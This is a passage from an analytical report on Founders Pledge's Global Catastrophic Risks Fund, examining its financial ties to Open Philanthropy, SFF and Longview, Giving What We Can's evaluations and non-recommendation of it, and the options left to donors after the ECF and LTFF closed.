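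Founders Pledge did publish the shares for FAR.AI and Apart Research in 2026. Donors could judge the fund's contribution much more easily if Founders Pledge also published them for Global Shield and the Carnegie Endowment.

### Coefficient Giving as partner and backer

Founders Pledge says it works on biosecurity with partners, "particularly Coefficient Giving", to fill gaps and bring in new donors, but it does not name a grant that the two made together. None of the fund's ten grants in 2025 was for biosecurity alone, so any shared work that year was probably research, advice or introductions to donors.

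Coefficient Giving's financial support for Founders Pledge is much easier to document. Besides the general support grants of 2020, 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy lists an early grant of $1.03 million, another of $5.22 million in 2018 and $250,000 for a "Multiplier Initiative". Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a further $4 million over two years, awarded in March 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Founders Pledge (2025) announced the same grant in April and said it would support operations in 2025 and 2026. The seven grants total about $15.3 million, more than four times what the GCR Fund had granted by the end of 2025.

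Open Philanthropy's grants also appear to make up a large part of Founders Pledge's budget. In the April announcement, Founders Pledge said that it had moved $35 to charity for every dollar it received for operations in its first decade, and that its community had granted $1.5 billion so far. Dividing $1.5 billion by 35 gives about $43 million in operating income. Open Philanthropy's grants before 2025 came to $11.3 million, or roughly a quarter of that. This estimate is rough, since the $1.5 billion may include some gifts from early 2025.

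Founders Pledge covers the fund's management costs, and Coefficient Giving helps cover Founders Pledge's costs, so Coefficient Giving probably pays part of the cost of running the fund. This complicates the fund's claim to be independent of the largest funders. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving influences which grants the managers make. The grant money comes from other donors, and a grantee that cannot take Coefficient Giving's money could still take the fund's. But that grantee would find it harder to show critics that it has no connection to Coefficient Giving. Founders Pledge also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient Giving, even as it says it fills gaps in that funder's grantmaking.

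Open Philanthropy also gave Longview $15.96 million in general support in October 2024. Two of the nuclear consortium's founding members therefore rely on the same large funder for some of their running costs, even though they choose grants separately.

### Links with SFF, the LTFF and the Patient Philanthropy Fund

No source lists a joint grant by the GCR Fund and SFF, and Founders Pledge's published grants include none made with the LTFF. But the fund and SFF support many of the same organisations, including FAR.AI, Apart Research, the EvalEval Coalition, Global Shield and the Tarbell Center.

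A connection between the two funders' grants is most likely at the Tarbell Center. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $583,000 for the centre, plus a $200,000 matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if the centre raised money elsewhere. The GCR Fund's $100,000 gift came with matching funds in the same year. If those funds came from Tallinn's pledge, the gift brought in money that the centre would otherwise have had to raise from someone else. But other donors also offer matches, and neither Founders Pledge nor SFF has confirmed a link.

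SFF lists Founders Pledge as the "receiving charity" for grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the second half of 2023 and in 2024, 2025 and 2026. These grants total about $2.87 million before matching pledges, mostly from Tallinn, with $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Founders Pledge appears to have received the donations as a registered charity and passed them on. SFF's donors used the Centre for Effective Altruism in the same way to support the think tank in 2021 and 2022. The money is not income for Founders Pledge or a grant from the GCR Fund, which made its own $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2026.

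Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund also made a grant to Longview's ECF in 2023. The fund had received about £1.56 million by the end of that year, but Founders Pledge's summary does not give the size of the grant. The ECF supported Pacific Forum a year later, so some money from Founders Pledge's donors may have reached Pacific Forum under Longview's name. The ECF is closing, so Founders Pledge will not be able to keep funding projects through it.

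## Do effective-altruism advisers recommend the fund to donors?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) recommended the GCR Fund until 2023. GWWC is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. GWWC now bases its recommendations on its assessments of evaluators and grantmakers, and it has never assessed the GCR Fund.

### How the fund lost its recommendation

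Giving What We Can (GWWC) used to recommend the GCR Fund because Founders Pledge managed it, according to GWWC's page for the fund, *Founders Pledge*. In 2023 GWWC limited its recommendations to charities and funds backed by evaluators it had investigated and decided to rely on. It had not investigated Founders Pledge, so it stopped recommending the fund. GWWC's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that several charities lost their recommendations for the same reason.

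The removal was therefore not a negative finding about the fund. But the earlier recommendation wasn't strong evidence for it either, because it was based on Founders Pledge's general reputation and not on a study of the fund's grants.

Donors can still give to the fund through GWWC, which applies a lower standard to programmes it merely supports. These programmes must work on a high-impact problem and take a reasonably promising approach, judging by public information. GWWC's description of the fund is somewhat out of date. Three of the six "recent past recipients" it names worked on biosecurity, including a Johns Hopkins project to get better protective equipment into the US national stockpile, but in 2025 the fund paid for biosecurity only where it overlapped with AI.

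### The 2023 assessments

GWWC limited itself to two evaluators in each cause area that year, and for catastrophic risks it chose the ECF and the LTFF. When a reader asked why it had picked them over the GCR Fund, GWWC gave two main reasons, neither of which concerned the GCR Fund's quality. The first was that its donors had been giving most to the LTFF, so an accurate evaluation of that fund would affect more money. The second was a survey of 16 effective-giving organisations, most of them national fundraising groups, which asked which evaluators they did not yet follow but might follow after a good review. Six named Longview Philanthropy, more than named any other evaluator except the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how charities affect wellbeing.

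GWWC's researchers worked for only about ten researcher-days on each organisation, and planning and correspondence took up much of that time. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) acknowledges the limits of GWWC's ECF assessment. The researchers saw nearly the whole case for several ECF grants, but for the rest they saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some considerations. They also read some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. They saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and not funded, so they learned little about how it rejects projects. They also lacked deep expertise in most of the subjects.

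There was also a conflict of interest. GWWC had started the ECF in 2022, asked Longview to choose the fund's grants, and written the launch announcement and grant reports. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation. GWWC and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

GWWC concluded that Longview had a solid process, used outside experts well, and seriously considered the case against each grant. It also found that some investigations were much less thorough than others and that Longview did not consistently check its forecasts. GWWC found that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic way of choosing among them, but was slow to answer applications and kept thin records of its reasoning. It found no clear, justifiable reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar. It recommended both and split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund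 equally between them.

GWWC also said that it knew of no clearly better option for donors, but it had not compared the GCR Fund with the other two. Townsend wrote in a footnote that GWWC had not yet evaluated the GCR Fund and aimed to do so "next year", meaning 2024. Founders Pledge knew what such an evaluation involved, because Matt Lerner, who now leads its catastrophic-risk programme, had commented on a draft of the ECF report.

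An evaluation of this kind would be especially useful for the GCR Fund because GWWC asks what would have happened without a grant. Longview had acknowledged that many ECF grants would be highly fungible, so GWWC also looked at Longview's other grantmaking. It saw indirect evidence that Longview agreed grant sizes and shared reasoning with other funders, though it did not check detailed examples. GWWC thought the LTFF was more likely to fund projects that would otherwise go unfunded. It did not consider the ECF's overlap with other funders necessarily bad, since Longview might be better placed to support a particular grantee. Public records leave the same questions open for the GCR Fund's grant to FAR.AI and its share of the Inter Mediate award, though they might be answerable from the fund's correspondence.

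### What happened to the planned assessment

Giving What We Can (GWWC) did not carry out its plan in 2024 and evaluated no catastrophic-risk funder that year. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* says the GCR Fund was not recommended because GWWC had not evaluated the fund.

GWWC did assess a different Founders Pledge fund that year, the Global Health and Development Fund, and decided not to recommend it. Founders Pledge aimed for its global health grants to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. GWWC found errors and poorly justified judgements in some of the rough calculations behind the grants, and thought the grants might fall short of that target as a result. It also worried that the senior researcher who managed the fund had just left and that too few colleagues were checking the work. Even so, GWWC thought the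 fund might be competitive with GiveWell, the leading evaluator of global health charities.

Most of this doesn't apply to the GCR Fund, which has different managers and makes grants that are much harder to quantify. The worry about staff may apply, since the GCR Fund's leadership has changed too.

The 2025 round covered only global health. GWWC doubled the time it spent to about 20 researcher-days per organisation, according to its *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. When it announced the results, GWWC listed new evaluations of the ECF, the LTFF and an animal welfare fund among its next priorities. It did not mention the GCR Fund. Longview and EA Funds then announced that they were closing the ECF and the LTFF, respectively.

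That left GWWC without a current recommendation for an outside fund in this area. It approached eight potential evaluators in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. GWWC aimed to have the results by December, but searches early that month found none. It plans a wider set of evaluations in early 2027, and EA Funds has already agreed to have its new Transformative AI Fund evaluated.

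GWWC has not evaluated the GCR Fund, but lists it as a promising option and a candidate for future evaluation. GWWC does not name the other seven organisations it approached. Founders Pledge may have been one of them and may have asked for more time, which would make sense for a new team with a short record, but there is no public evidence either way.

The lack of a recommendation does not seem to have hurt the GCR Fund's finances much. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists the transfers that the ECF and the LTFF received from that source. In 2025 the ECF received about $449,000, £119,000 and €32,000, roughly $640,000 in total, and the LTFF received slightly more. If the $1.5 million that Longview reported for the ECF that year includes these transfers, they made up about two fifths of it. A recommendation also brings direct gifts, so its full value was higher. But the GCR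 Fund took in $8.25 million in 2025 without one. Because the fund has wealthy members behind it, an evaluation would matter more as a check on quality than as a source of money.

### Is the evidence for these funds weaker?

After the 2024 round, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that GWWC seemed to hold catastrophic-risk funds to a lower standard. GWWC had turned down Founders Pledge's global health fund over specific problems in its calculations, but recommended the ECF and the LTFF after evaluations with conflicts of interest, limited access to records and little expert help. Because GWWC presented all its recommendations together, the reader had assumed that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell until they looked at what the LTFF funded. They worried that weaker checks could let through more waste or even fraud.

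Michael Townsend, who wrote the 2023 reports and had since left GWWC, replied that GWWC tries to help donors do the most good they can given their own worldview, which is different from sending them to the most thoroughly researched option. Someone who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously might still want to give to the LTFF, even if its evaluations were worse than GiveWell's. Townsend also pointed out that GWWC depends on the state of evaluation in each field, which is less advanced for animal welfare than for global health.

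Other readers were only partly persuaded, since a funder that takes more risk in pursuit of rare, large successes still has to reason carefully about how large and how likely those successes would be. One suggestion was to put a small label beside higher-risk options. Townsend was open to better ways of presenting the difference but worried that warnings could put donors off more than the facts justified. A GWWC researcher added that repeated evaluations give every fund a reason to improve, since a fund that falls behind its rivals may lose its recommendation.

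Townsend's reply is a good defence of giving to catastrophic-risk work when the evidence is thin, but it is less help in choosing among funds that do such work. A donor who most fears nuclear war has a reason to support nuclear policy, but still needs a reason to choose the GCR Fund over Longview's nuclear fund. If the objection is right, the assessments established less than donors may have thought, so the gap between an assessed fund and the GCR Fund is smaller than it appears from GWWC's list. But that lowers confidence in the ECF and the LTFF without raising it in the GCR Fund, which hasn't had even a short outside review.

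A future evaluation may not settle which fund is best. GWWC studied two funds in 2023 and could not rank them. An evaluation is more likely to find faults, as GWWC's evaluation of Founders Pledge's global health fund did.

The GCR Fund may also have to meet an easier standard now than in 2024. GWWC compares a new candidate with the evaluators it already relies on in the same area. If it relies on none in that area, the candidate only has to be plausibly among the best options for donors who share its worldview. The closures have left the field almost empty. But if GWWC approves the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund first, it will be able to compare much of the GCR Fund's work with that of a direct rival.

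### Other advisers and a vote by donors

In its closing notice for the ECF, Longview Philanthropy pointed the fund's donors to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, though it said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. It did not mention the GCR Fund. This shows a mild preference at most, since GWWC had handled the ECF's donations for four years and was the obvious place to send its donors.

In GWWC's survey, the national groups were willing to consider following an evaluator if GWWC reviewed it favourably, so the lack of a favourable review could make other advisers less likely to recommend the GCR Fund too. Townsend reported how many organisations named Longview but gave no figure for Founders Pledge.

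The fund has been a candidate in one public vote, the Effective Altruism Forum's "donation election" of late 2023, in which 341 users decided how to divide $34,856 among charities and funds. Christian Ruhl, then the fund's manager, set up the fundraiser recorded in Founders Pledge's *Election Candidate*. It raised $60, just over the $50 the organisers required to add a candidate.

The GCR Fund did not win any money in the election. About 13% of voters gave it some of their points, and it placed 17th of 24 candidates with 2% of the initial total. The LTFF came second on the initial count with 10%, but it also missed the final three after the organisers eliminated weaker candidates and redistributed their supporters' points. The results can't be compared with support for the ECF because it is not among the candidates listed in *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* (Lizka,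 2023).

This is weak evidence about quality. The voters were mostly heavy users of one website. The LTFF had also been making grants since 2017, while the GCR Fund was only about a year old. But the result suggests that the fund was not an obvious choice for committed effective altruists at the time, even those who cared about catastrophic risks.

### Choosing between the funds

In 2023 a donor could give to the GCR Fund, the ECF or the LTFF. The ECF generally supported larger organisations whose work most donors could understand, while the LTFF was more willing to back individuals and small, new projects. By December 2026 only the GCR Fund, of the three, was still taking donations.

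Longview promised to include gifts to the ECF in its final round if GWWC received them by 30 September 2026. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. A donor who would once have picked the ECF or the LTFF now has these options:

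| Fund | New donations | What it supports | GWWC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR Fund | Open | Great-power conflict, nuclear weapons, AI, biosecurity | None |
| ECF | Closed | Larger organisations in AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy | Positive in 2023 |
| LTFF | Closed | Individuals and small projects, mostly in AI | Positive in 2023 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Open | Early AI projects, typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Planned for early 2027 |
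| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Open | Nuclear policy | Started in 2026 |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Open | Whatever GWWC's research favours | Run by GWWC itself |

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF, but GWWC does not count the LTFF's evaluation in favour of the new team. Donors who valued the ECF for covering several risks at once have two main choices. They can give to the GCR Fund and trust Founders Pledge's new managers without an outside review, or give to the Risks and Resilience Fund and let GWWC decide later where the money goes. GWWC expects to hold at least part of the money received since October until it finishes its evaluations in early 2027.

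GWWC suggests the alternatives on its platform, including the GCR Fund, to donors who want their money allocated sooner. It is doubtful that the GCR Fund would be faster, because the grants its managers have described from the first half of 2026 and October used only about a sixth of the balance it held in December 2025. Unless the managers have made large grants they have not yet published, a new gift could wait at least as long there as in GWWC's own fund.
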